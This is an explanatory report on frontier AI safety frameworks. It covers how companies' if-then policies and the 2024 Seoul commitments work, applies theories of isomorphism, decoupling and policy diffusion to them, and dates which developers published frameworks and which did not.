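# How frontier AI safety frameworks spread across companies and countries, and whether they converged

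## What is a frontier AI safety framework?

A frontier AI safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer explains which severe harms its most capable models could help cause, how it will test for the abilities that could lead to those harms, and what it will do if a model has those abilities. "Frontier" refers to general-purpose models at or beyond the level of the most advanced ones in existence. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, for example, counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or if the economic damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

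Companies have different names for the document. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and xAI has a Risk Management Framework. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls them all Frontier AI Safety Frameworks. The first appeared in September 2023, after METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea. METR's comparison of the texts, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), counts twelve companies that had published one. California now requires large developers to publish one, and the European Union has written similar steps into its code of practice for general-purpose AI.

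Most of the companies worry about the same few dangers. A model might help malicious people build biological weapons, or automate cyberattacks on important systems. It might also do AI research as well as human experts, and so speed up development until new models arrive faster than anyone can check them.

### The if-then structure

Anthropic describes its policy as a set of "if-then" commitments, under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of ability. When the company writes the policy, the dangerous model does not exist yet, and nobody knows when it will. Safeguards cost money and can make a product less useful, so a developer has little reason to put the strictest ones on a model that could not hurt anyone. An if-then rule avoids putting them on harmless models, and it lets the company commit to them before it has a particular launch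 to protect.

A complete framework has five parts. The developer starts with a threat model, which describes who might use an AI system to cause harm, what harm they might cause, and how. From this it derives a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model could enable someone to cause that harm in that way. An evaluation tests whether a model has reached the threshold. If it has, the developer must put a safeguard in place. A halting condition requires the developer to stop developing or deploying the model if the safeguard is missing or too weak.

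A framework can easily fail if one part is weak or missing. A company that imagines the wrong attacker will measure the wrong ability, and one that tests carelessly will miss a threshold its model has already crossed. Without a halting condition, the framework doesn't require the company to stop development if a safeguard isn't ready in time. Not all frameworks contain every part. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks it reviewed and conditions for halting development in eight.

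### One threshold from start to finish

Helping a novice make a known biological weapon is a good example, because several companies have a threshold for it. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has all five parts.

OpenAI worries that a capable model would make biological or chemical attacks with known agents by terrorists without state backing more likely and more frequent. A risk must meet five criteria to be among those OpenAI tracks most closely. There must be a plausible causal path to severe harm, the company must be able to measure the relevant ability, and the harm must be severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

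OpenAI calls the corresponding threshold "High". A model reaches it when its "meaningful counterfactual assistance" would let a novice, someone with basic training in a relevant field, produce a known type of biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means that OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, so a model that merely repeats what a search engine would have found does not qualify. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that the definition could refer to 0.01% of novices or to all of them. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree about whether the same model had reached the threshold.

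For the evaluation, OpenAI runs automated tests covering five stages of making and using a biological weapon: the first idea, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Some questions are about fixing laboratory procedures that go wrong. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, since an attacker may find a way around refusals, and they give it the best supporting software available. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results and either judges whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for slower and more expensive evidence, such as a laboratory study or attempts by outside experts to draw dangerous help out of the model.

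If the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI requires two kinds of protection. Security controls are meant to stop thieves from taking the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. Safeguards against misuse are meant to stop customers from getting dangerous help from the model. The company might train the model to refuse such requests and withstand attempts to bypass its refusals, monitor use to catch offenders early, or restrict access to people it trusts. Staff must write down how well each measure works and what risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

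Until they do, OpenAI promises not to deploy the model. At the High threshold, this halting condition stops only deployment, and the company may keep developing the model under its security controls. Development halts at a further threshold, "Critical", which a model reaches if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new agent, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. Even then, the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model might have reached Critical in cybersecurity.

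Two further provisions loosen the condition. First, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Second, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if it judges that the overall risk of severe harm will not meaningfully rise, publicly acknowledges the change, and stays more protective than the other developer.

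Companies that agree on a threshold can still differ in what they commit to do when a model reaches it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) sets a threshold for much the same ability, which is significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The company promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against this, including software that screens conversations for dangerous content. But it now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It promises to delay development and deployment only in certain competitive situations, for instance when it has a model that could automate AI research and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. In other cases it would "strongly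 consider" a pause.

Thresholds of this kind have already had some effect. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released new models with stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out help with biological weapons. None of the three had shown that its model would enable a novice to build one. How a company handles such uncertainty therefore matters as much as where it sets the threshold.

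### What the signatories promised at Seoul

Each of these documents is one company's own policy. The nearest thing to a common standard is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, Samsung Electronics and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to them at first, and four more joined later. The companies made the promises about thresholds and frameworks in these commitments. The Seoul Declaration, which ten countries and the European Union issued the same day, is a general statement about cooperation on AI (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

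*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, commits signatories to assessing the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. Each signatory must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. It must also describe its mitigations, including the protection of unreleased model weights, and the procedure it will follow when a model reaches a threshold.

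The most demanding promise is that a signatory will develop or deploy a model further only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve this, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The Seoul commitment makes no exception for what competitors do.

OpenAI's High threshold marks an ability that a model has before anyone adds safeguards, whereas the Seoul threshold marks the level of risk that remains after mitigation. A model can therefore cross OpenAI's threshold and stay under the Seoul one if the safeguards work. Signatories may define their thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or a mix of these. They promise to take advice from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate. But each company sets its own threshold, so the strength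 of its promise to stop depends on the threshold it chooses. Tech Monitor noted at the time that the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition.

The remaining duties concern accountability and openness. A signatory must assign internal responsibility for the commitments and provide enough resources to meet them. It must tell the public how it is carrying them out, although it may withhold information that would increase risk, or sensitive commercial information if disclosure would do disproportionate harm. It must also explain "how, if at all" outsiders help check its framework and its compliance with it, so a company that involves no outsiders could meet this requirement by saying so.

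Finally, each signatory promised to publish a framework focused on severe risks, as a few companies had already done. The deadline was the next summit in the series, held in Paris in February 2025.

The signatories describe their commitments as voluntary. They name no body to verify compliance and no penalty for breaking the commitments, and they reserve the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly. The British government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) as guidance, not law. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that when the magazine asked the responsible ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and whether voluntary ones were enough, the ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

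### Signing, publishing, resembling, complying

A company that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a framework, but it may not have published one yet. In December 2025 there were twenty signatories, while METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in September and December 2023, months before the Seoul commitments existed.

Headings are a misleading guide to how similar two published frameworks are. For example, two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, might each publish a framework with the same four headings.

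| Heading | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. | The model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. |
| Evaluation | We treat the threshold as crossed unless our tests rule the ability out. | We treat the threshold as not crossed unless our tests prove the ability. |
| Safeguards | Outside experts must try to break the safeguards, and fail, before release. | The product team selects safeguards that it considers proportionate. |
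| Halting | If the threshold is crossed and the safeguards fall short, we withhold the model and stop training it. | If the threshold is not crossed, we release on schedule and improve safeguards afterwards. |

Suppose both companies train equally capable models and get the same test results. A few novices made real progress with the model's help, most did not, and the testers cannot agree on what this means. Alder must treat its model as dangerous, and if outside experts then break the safeguards, it may not release the model or continue training it. Birch must release its model on schedule. Comparing only the frameworks' headings would miss this difference, because the headings are the same.

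Real frameworks differ in the same way, though less starkly. METR lists both G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, and the chip maker NVIDIA among the companies with conditions for halting development. G42 commits to pausing further work on a model's capabilities if it cannot reach the level of security the model requires. In the passage METR quotes, NVIDIA refers to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" without specifying when a pause would be necessary.

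Comparing the texts of frameworks cannot show whether companies follow them. There was reason to doubt compliance even before the Seoul summit. At the previous summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four leading developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Politico reported in April 2024, according to Computer Weekly, that three of the four had not yet given the British government's AI safety institute that access. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarks for AI-generated content and worst on the security of model weights.

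A company can also narrowly miss its own rules. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of its policy. In the October 2024 entry, it admits that it finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended, and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval to six months. Outsiders can discuss the late evaluation because Anthropic had committed to a specific interval. If a developer promises only to test "regularly", no one can show that it tested three days late. Birch promised so little that it could release its model on schedule and truthfully report that it had fully followed its framework.

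## Why would companies and states copy one another's rules?

Birch wrote, approved and published a framework that does not change how it tests or releases its models. Sociologists have studied behaviour like this in schools, hospitals and businesses since the 1970s, and political scientists have separately studied why governments adopt one another's laws. Explanations from both fields could apply to AI developers, but they lead to different predictions about what a developer will do after publishing a framework.

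### Adopting rules for legitimacy

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) notes that researchers kept finding organisations that broke their own rules, left decisions unimplemented and made their inspections too vague to be useful. These findings did not fit the usual view at the time, which was that organisations create departments, policies and procedures to coordinate complicated work. If formal rules often fail to govern the work, efficiency cannot fully explain why organisations keep adding more.

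They argued that an organisation with the expected rules gains legitimacy, meaning that outsiders accept it as proper and responsible. They called such rules "myths". A myth presents a social aim as a technical matter with a correct method, and people take the method for granted without checking its results. The method may still work. For example, a company needs a No Smoking sign to avoid charges of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces it. Another example is an economic forecast that nobody reads or believes. It reassures investors beforehand, and if the plan fails, managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure.

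Investors lend more readily to an organisation with the expected structures, and employees and government agencies are quicker to trust it. An organisation without them looks careless, so an AI developer that had no framework when most others did would have a harder time defending itself after an accident.

Powerful organisations also help decide what counts as proper. In Meyer and Rowan's example, car makers try to influence the legal standards for a satisfactory car, and rivals must then compete under rules that suit the established firms. A company that wrote an early AI framework could benefit in the same way if a government later made something like it compulsory.

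Ceremonial adoption means taking on a formal policy for its legitimacy, with little effect on conduct. Meyer and Rowan explain why it can be stable. General rules fit particular situations badly, and different audiences want incompatible things, so an organisation that enforced all its rules would keep exposing its own failures. It can avoid this by decoupling, which means keeping the formal policy while letting the work vary. Decoupled organisations tend to have vague goals and to count procedures instead of results. Hospitals, for instance, treat patients but avoid examining closely how many they cure. Decoupled organisations also try to minimise inspection, and outsiders often cooperate, since an accrediting agency finds it easier to accept a credential than to investigate the work behind it. As a result, organisations in one industry can have much the same formal structure and behave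 very differently.

Decoupling is easiest where outsiders cannot judge the product. A customer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to show that a school has failed to educate one of its graduates. AI frameworks are more like schools in this respect, because they exist to prevent rare disasters, and a year without a disaster is weak evidence that the framework prevented one.

Meyer and Rowan supported their theory with illustrations and did not test it statistically. They did propose tests, such as checking whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include economic projections. They did not claim that ceremonial adopters are cynics. People who publicly commit to a policy often work hard in private to make things run well. Meyer and Rowan also took no position on whether society would be better off if organisations followed their rules more closely.

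### Coercion, imitation and professional norms

In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) asked why the expected rules would be the same for everyone in an organisational field. They used this term for the producers, suppliers, customers and regulators that make up a recognised area of activity. They noticed that, paradoxically, organisations in a field become more alike as each tries to improve itself for sensible reasons. They called this process isomorphism and proposed three causes.

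Coercive isomorphism comes from pressure by an organisation that others depend on, usually a government but sometimes a large customer or parent company. DiMaggio and Powell expected it to be strongest where an organisation depends heavily on a single source of money or permission. A developer that sells mostly to one government should therefore adopt that government's preferred rules sooner than a developer with thousands of private customers.

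Mimetic isomorphism is imitation under uncertainty. When managers do not know which methods achieve their goals, or the goals themselves are ambiguous, copying an organisation that looks successful takes little effort and is easy to defend. AI developers are in this position because nobody has settled how to measure whether a model could help start an epidemic, or how much risk is too much.

Normative isomorphism occurs when organizations become alike because their staff share professional norms. People who trained together, read the same papers and attend the same meetings bring a shared idea of good practice to whichever company hires them. The effect should be strongest where companies recruit from a narrow pool and their staff are active in professional networks.

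DiMaggio and Powell also thought that the reasons for adoption change over time. Early adopters mostly want to perform better. Once a practice is common, later adopters take it up because they would look odd without it. The first and twelfth adopters of an AI framework could therefore have had different reasons, even if their texts were identical.

The research does not justify inferring that a company will ignore its framework because it adopted it under pressure. Whether the company follows the framework has to be judged from evidence of its conduct. Boxenbaum's review of the field, *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, found that scholars had paid surprisingly little attention to how isomorphism (organizations becoming alike) and decoupling (a gap between formal policy and practice) relate.

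### Following a policy without achieving its goal

Even a company that follows its framework exactly may not make anyone safer. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds of decoupling. The familiar kind, between policy and practice, occurs when an organisation fails to do what its policy requires. The second, between means and ends, occurs when it does everything the policy requires but the activity has little to do with the goal. They argue that the second kind has become the more common and consequential of the two, because demands for accountability and transparency now push organisations to carry out their policies.

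Suppose Alder, the stricter of the two hypothetical companies, runs every biological test in its framework on schedule. The tests consist of written questions, but a lack of practical laboratory skill is what stops most novices from making a weapon. Alder would comply perfectly and still know little about the danger.

Bromley and Powell expect that when an organisation monitors activities whose link to its goals is unclear, its internal structure will become more complicated, it will reform itself perpetually, and it will often divert resources from its core goals. A company that often revises its safety framework may therefore be learning, or it may keep adjusting procedures because it cannot tell whether they work.

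An auditor can find the first gap by comparing a company's records with its policy. Anthropic's evaluation that finished three days late is a small example. To find the second gap, someone must check whether the tests predict real danger and whether the safeguards reduce it. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) similarly calls for research on corporate social responsibility to study both whether companies carry out their activities and how those activities affect society and the environment.

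### How governments influence one another

Political scientists call it diffusion when one government's choice changes what another is likely to do. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, in *Introduction: The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (2006), describe four ways this can happen. Through coercion, a powerful state or international body makes a policy a condition of something others need, such as a loan. Through competition, a government changes its policy to avoid losing business to a rival that has already changed. Through learning, a government revises its beliefs about what works after seeing results elsewhere. Through emulation, a government adopts a policy because respected peers treat it as the proper thing to do, whether or not there is evidence that it works.

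Both the sociological and the political lists include coercion, and emulation covers much of what DiMaggio and Powell called mimetic and normative isomorphism. Learning and competition matter here because they give an adopter practical reasons to resemble others. OpenAI's exception for when rivals have weaker safeguards clearly allows competition to influence its rules. Competition could also raise standards, for example if business customers refused to buy from a developer without a framework.

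Learning is hard to tell apart from emulation, or imitation, because both end with one actor doing what another did. Charles Shipan and Craig Volden, in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), suggested that a learner looks at the policy and its effects, while an imitator looks at who adopted it. A company that studied what Anthropic's framework had achieved before writing its own would be learning, while one that would have copied whatever Anthropic published would be imitating.

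Shipan and Volden tested the four mechanisms on antismoking rules in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000 and found signs of all four. The effect of imitation faded soonest, and large cities were better at learning and less prone to imitate. Studies of economic policy had different results. In the conclusion to a later book on the spread of liberal policies, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons reported strong support for competition and emulation, but they thought learning in the textbook sense requires more information and better inference than governments can manage. Competition mattered most where investors could see a direct link between a policy and their returns, as with taxes and investor protections.

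The effects of AI frameworks, like those of economic policy, are harder to observe than the effects of smoking bans. A city council can see fairly quickly whether a ban empties its restaurants, but a developer cannot see whether a rival's framework has prevented a catastrophe. It can still learn smaller things, such as what an evaluation costs or whether testing every three months is practical.

### Borrowed norms and local changes

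Amitav Acharya's *How Ideas Spread* (2004) describes how people change a foreign norm as they adopt it, a process he called localisation. Local officials or experts trusted by their own society select the parts of a foreign idea that fit existing beliefs, reinterpret or drop the rest, and present the result as an extension of local practice. Diffusion research can otherwise make the adopters look passive.

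His cases came from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, whose members hold firmly to a norm of not interfering in one another's internal affairs. They adapted European ideas about common security into a regional forum built on consultation. Proposals to let members involve themselves in one another's domestic problems fared badly because they directly conflicted with that norm.

Localisation can look like decoupling, because in both cases adopters use a familiar term but don't act as it would lead outsiders to expect. The difference is whether they mean their own version and follow it. A government would be localising the term "capability threshold" if it used it for content that endangers public order and its regulators enforced that rule. If it instead copied a foreign definition word for word and no one ever ran a test, the rule would be decoupled from practice.

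### Galton's problem

In 1889 the anthropologist Edward Tylor used statistics on marriage customs in about 350 societies to argue that certain customs tend to occur together. Francis Galton objected that some of these societies might have borrowed their customs from a common source, in which case Tylor was counting copies of one original as independent cases. Social scientists still call this Galton's problem.

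Two actors with the same problem may reach the same answer without either influencing the other. Simmons and colleagues describe independent decision-making as the standard assumption in political economy for decades, so anyone claiming diffusion has to show that influence explains the similarity better. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, published frameworks within about three months of each other in 2023. Both were training similar models and worried about biological weapons. Even if neither had read the other's work, each might have decided to test for that danger and to add safeguards if it appeared.

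A shared deadline causes a similar difficulty. The Seoul signatories all had one, so a cluster of frameworks around February 2025 could arise from that common pressure even if no company cared what the others did.

The best evidence of copying is a similarity that the problem itself does not require. Every developer worried about biological weapons needs some test of biological knowledge, so finding such a test in two frameworks proves little. Copying is much more likely if both contain the same unusual phrase, arbitrary number or mistake. The case can be strengthened if a document acknowledges its source or if staff moved between the companies. Statistics will not help much with so few frameworks. METR counted only twelve, whereas Shipan and Volden could compare hundreds of cities over 25 years.

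### How to measure convergence

Diffusion means that one company's or state's policy influences another's, while convergence only means that policies have become more alike over time, for whatever reason. Katharina Holzinger and Christoph Knill, in *Causes and Conditions of Cross-National Policy Convergence* (2005), separate the degree of convergence from its direction, because policies can become more alike while getting stricter, looser or neither on average.

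Researchers measure convergence in three main ways. Sigma-convergence is a fall in variation, often measured by the standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average). Beta-convergence means that those who started lowest improve most. Delta-convergence is movement towards a particular model, such as an international standard or a leader's policy.

These measures can give different results. Suppose an expert scores five companies' halting conditions from 0 to 10, with 10 the strictest, and again two years later.

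| Company | First score | Second score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 9 | 5 | −4 |
| Cedar | 7 | 4 | −3 |
| Elm | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Fir | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Birch | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| **Average** | **5.0** | **3.6** | **−1.4** |
| **Standard deviation** | **2.8** | **1.0** | **−1.8** |

Variation has fallen by almost two thirds, so the companies have converged. The average standard has also fallen, by more than a quarter. A test for beta-convergence would be positive, because the companies that started lower narrowed the gap with those that started higher. But Birch improved by only one point, and most of the gap closed because Alder and Cedar weakened their promises.

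Whether there was delta-convergence depends on which model the companies are compared with. Their average distance from an ideal framework with a score of 10 grew from 5 points to 6.4, while their average distance from an industry template with a score of 4 shrank from 2.6 points to 0.8. A researcher who reported only that companies had moved closer to the template would omit that the template was weak.

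New companies can also distort the result. If a sixth company published its first framework in time for the second round and scored 10, the standard deviation would rise from 1.0 to 2.6, even though the other five had changed nothing. Tracking the same companies over time and reporting newcomers separately avoids this problem.

### Could the theory be wrong?

Isomorphism can seem to fit any outcome. A sociologist can credit isomorphism if frameworks look alike, say that companies have decoupled if they ignore their frameworks, say that local actors have adapted the texts if they differ, and say that a company was under too little pressure if it publishes nothing. Beckert (2010) adds to the difficulty by arguing that the mechanisms DiMaggio and Powell identified can also support divergence. For example, two governments could coerce their own companies into adopting different rules.

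Each part of the theory can be tested. Coercion would be a poor explanation if companies that depend on government contracts or licences adopted frameworks no earlier than others and followed official wording no more closely. The case for imitation would weaken if frameworks shared only the features that any developer facing the same danger would need. The case for professional norms would weaken if safety staff moved between companies and the companies' frameworks did not change afterwards. If companies under the same pressures steadily diverged, that would count against isomorphism in general.

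Evidence could also refute the legitimacy argument. If a prominent developer dropped its framework and lost no customers, staff or political goodwill, the framework was probably not protecting its legitimacy. If a company invited inspectors in, published their criticisms and held back a profitable model because its halting condition required it, it would be hard to call its adoption ceremonial.

Several mechanisms can operate at once, and a company may revise its framework for a different reason than the main one it had for publishing it. The table below applies each mechanism to AI frameworks as if it were the main cause. It uses mimetic and normative isomorphism in place of emulation.

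| Mechanism | Timing | Wording | Order of adoption | Revisions | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Clusters around deadlines and new laws | Follows the official text | The most dependent companies go first | Follow changes in official demands | Closest to the text where someone checks |
| Mimetic isomorphism | Speeds up after a prominent company publishes | Repeats incidental details of that company's text | Prominent companies first, uncertain ones later | Follow the prominent company, whether stricter or looser | Often loose, especially among late adopters |
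| Normative isomorphism | Follows the hiring of safety specialists | Shares technical vocabulary | Companies with the closest professional ties go first | Follow new methods in the profession | Close to the text where specialists have authority |
| Learning | Follows evidence about earlier frameworks | Keeps what worked and drops what did not | Companies best able to judge the evidence go first | Follow test results and incidents | Close to the text, since the company wants the results |
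| Competition | Follows a direct rival's move | Matches the rival on points that customers notice | Close rivals move together | Match the rival, up or down | Strictest where customers can check |
| Localisation | Follows the arrival of a trusted local advocate | Combines foreign terms with local content | Places where the idea fits existing rules go first | Move towards local practice | Follows the local version |
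| Independent response | Follows each company's own technical progress | Has similar aims but different phrases and numbers | Companies nearest to dangerous capabilities go first | Follow the company's own models | Varies with the company's own view of the risk |

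## Who has adopted a framework, when, and who has not?

The dates when companies first published their frameworks can help distinguish imitation from a response to a deadline. Imitation should speed up after a prominent company publishes.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) dates every public version of the twelve known frameworks. The table below compares the date of each company's first version with the opening dates of two summits, Seoul (21 May 2024) and Paris (10 February 2025). The Paris summit was the signatories' deadline.

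| Company | Home | First version | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 19 September 2023 | 8 months before Seoul |
| OpenAI | United States | 18 December 2023 | 5 months before Seoul |
| Google DeepMind | United States (parent company) | 17 May 2024 | 4 days before Seoul |
| Naver | South Korea | 17 June 2024 | 4 weeks after Seoul |
| Magic | United States | 2 July 2024 | 6 weeks after Seoul |
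| Meta | United States | 3 February 2025 | 7 days before Paris |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | 6 February 2025 | 4 days before Paris |
| Microsoft | United States | 8 February 2025 | 2 days before Paris |
| Amazon | United States | 9 February 2025 | 1 day before Paris |
| xAI | United States | 10 February 2025 (draft) | The day Paris opened |
| Cohere | Canada | 11 February 2025 | 1 day after Paris opened |
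| NVIDIA | United States | 17 February 2025 | 7 days after Paris opened |

Zhu retrieved some of the files from an internet archive, so a few dates may be off by a day or two. NVIDIA's date is the least certain. An earlier copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which tracks which companies have published frameworks, included xAI's draft but still listed NVIDIA as having no framework. Either NVIDIA published its document later than the date on it, or METR took a while to find it.

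### Did the deadline matter?

The early dates do not suggest that companies were rapidly imitating each other. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind published five months after OpenAI. Two more companies published in the six weeks after the Seoul summit, and then nobody did for seven months. Seven companies then published between 3 and 17 February 2025. If the nine frameworks published between the summit and 17 February had appeared at an even rate, about half of one would have been expected in those fifteen days. Google DeepMind also released the second version of its framework on 4 February.

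Bengio and colleagues report that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025. According to Zhu's dates, all of that growth happened within fifteen days. In September 2026, Zhu still counted the same twelve companies.

Meta went first in February, ahead of the other six companies. Microsoft and Amazon had probably been preparing their frameworks for the summit for some time, because copying Meta would have meant writing a policy and getting it past their lawyers and executives within a week. They may still have borrowed from earlier frameworks, but only a comparison of the wording could show that.

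The deadline carried no penalty, so it was at most a mild form of coercion. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, reported three days before the Paris summit that the signatories were expected to share their efforts by then. A company that missed the date risked some embarrassment in front of the governments it had made the promise to. Thirteen of the sixteen original signatories had no framework when the Seoul summit opened. The risk of embarrassment was enough for seven of them, which had one by 11 February 2025. The other six had no new deadline after the summit and still had no framework in September 2026.

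Eight of the twelve companies with frameworks promised one before publishing it, and some of those might have published anyway. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) and Zhu both describe all twelve as having published after the Seoul summit, but Zhu's own dates put three of them before it. Google DeepMind published four days before the summit and may have had it in mind, while Anthropic and OpenAI had published months earlier. Magic, a Californian start-up that wants to automate programming and research, published in July 2024 but did not sign the Seoul commitments until February 2025, when MLex reported that it was joining along with NVIDIA and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

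### Who has not published

Twelve of the twenty signatories have published a framework, and eight have not. The current version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of those eight as having published nothing and treats IBM and Samsung as special cases. Several important developers never signed.

| Company | Home | Signed the Seoul commitments | What it has published |
|---|---|---|---|
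| Mistral AI | France | May 2024 | No framework |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | China | May 2024 | No framework |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | May 2024 | No framework |
| Inflection AI | United States | May 2024 | No framework |
| IBM | United States | May 2024 | A summary of its existing AI governance practices |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | May 2024 | A safety framework for AI that runs on its devices |
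| MiniMax | China | February 2025 | No framework |
| 01.AI | China | February 2025 | No framework |
| DeepSeek | China | No | No framework |
| Alibaba | China | No | No framework |
| Moonshot AI | China | No | Not among the twelve publishers |
| ByteDance | China | No | Not among the twelve publishers |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides a second, independent check on four of these companies. The index, for which the campaigning non-profit has outside experts grade AI companies, found no published framework at Mistral, Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba's cloud division in evidence up to 3 June 2026. Six months earlier, the *AI Safety Index* (2025) had reported that Z.ai was developing a plan for existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster.

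Mistral is therefore well over a year past the deadline. It has kept releasing models, and Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported a new one on 29 October. Neither Zhu's count nor the Future of Life Institute's would include a framework that Mistral issued after September.

When the UK government announced the commitments, it stressed that companies from the United States, China and the Middle East had all agreed, and it singled out Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body in Abu Dhabi. Neither has published a framework, which undermines the international reach the government had promoted.

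METR's total also depends on what it counts as a framework. It excludes the IBM and Samsung documents because they are not policies for managing severe risks from a company's most capable models. It includes the documents from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, although it found no capability thresholds in them. Signatories to the Seoul commitments agreed to set thresholds, so a stricter count would exclude these three companies and leave nine publishers.

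### How the publishers differ from the rest

Nine of the eleven American signatories have published a framework, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere. None of the three Chinese signatories has published one. If nationality made no difference, a gap at least this large in the Americans' favor would occur by chance about once in 25 times.

That does not show that being American was the cause. The American signatories include most of the richest companies on the list and most of those closest to the frontier. They also compete for the same staff and deal with the same politicians. To separate these influences, a researcher would want to compare companies that differ in only one of them, but twenty cases allow few such comparisons. For example, none of the three Chinese signatories published a framework, so they can't be compared with a Chinese signatory that did. In so small a group,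 testing enough traits will also turn up one that seems to matter only by chance.

The twenty companies are not a representative sample of AI developers either. Every company on METR's list of publishers has signed the Seoul commitments, but this doesn't show that signing leads to publishing. The companies most willing to publish were probably also the most willing to sign, and Magic published before it signed.

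A small sample is more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming them, because one counterexample can refute a claim that some trait is decisive. For example, a company's home country cannot fully explain whether it adopted a framework. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are both in Abu Dhabi and signed at the same time, yet only G42 published a framework. Naver and Samsung are both South Korean, but only Naver published one that METR accepts.

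The first three companies to publish frameworks were close to the frontier. They were also the three that added biological safeguards to new models in 2025, so they had the most immediate use for a framework. Later publishers did not follow this pattern, as Naver and Magic, neither a leader in the field, published seven months before Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

Companies with and without frameworks do not differ neatly by type of customer. Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon sell AI to businesses, but so do IBM and Mistral. Mistral's customers may have other priorities, though. The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026) reported that European institutions were largely shut out of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, and that Mistral was likely to pitch its own model as a lower-risk, home-grown one. A European bank worried about losing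 access to its AI supplier has little reason to reject Mistral for lacking a framework.

Legal exposure does not directly explain why any company first published a framework. The EU Code of Practice and SB 53 both came after February 2025, and neither had led a thirteenth company to publish one by September 2026. Some companies may have published early to influence such rules or prepare for them, but we cannot tell from the dates alone.

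### Why a company might not publish

The cost of drafting a framework is probably not what kept the other companies from publishing one. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) provides sample wording with blanks to fill in, which anyone may copy freely. METR has also written an example for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier, and it offers to help companies directly. The risk-management organisation SaferAI co-wrote G42's framework, according to its founder's talk *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025). Magic published a framework as a start-up, while IBM and Samsung could easily have paid for one. METR's example appeared in August 2025, and no new company published a framework in the following year.

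Following a framework is more expensive than publishing one, because a developer has to pay for evaluations, outside experts and better security, and may have to delay a product. This expense would deter a company that intends to follow its framework more than one that only wants to appear to have a policy. A company without a framework is therefore not necessarily less careful than one that has one. In the 2026 index, xAI, which has a framework, scored lower overall than Z.ai and Alibaba, which do not.

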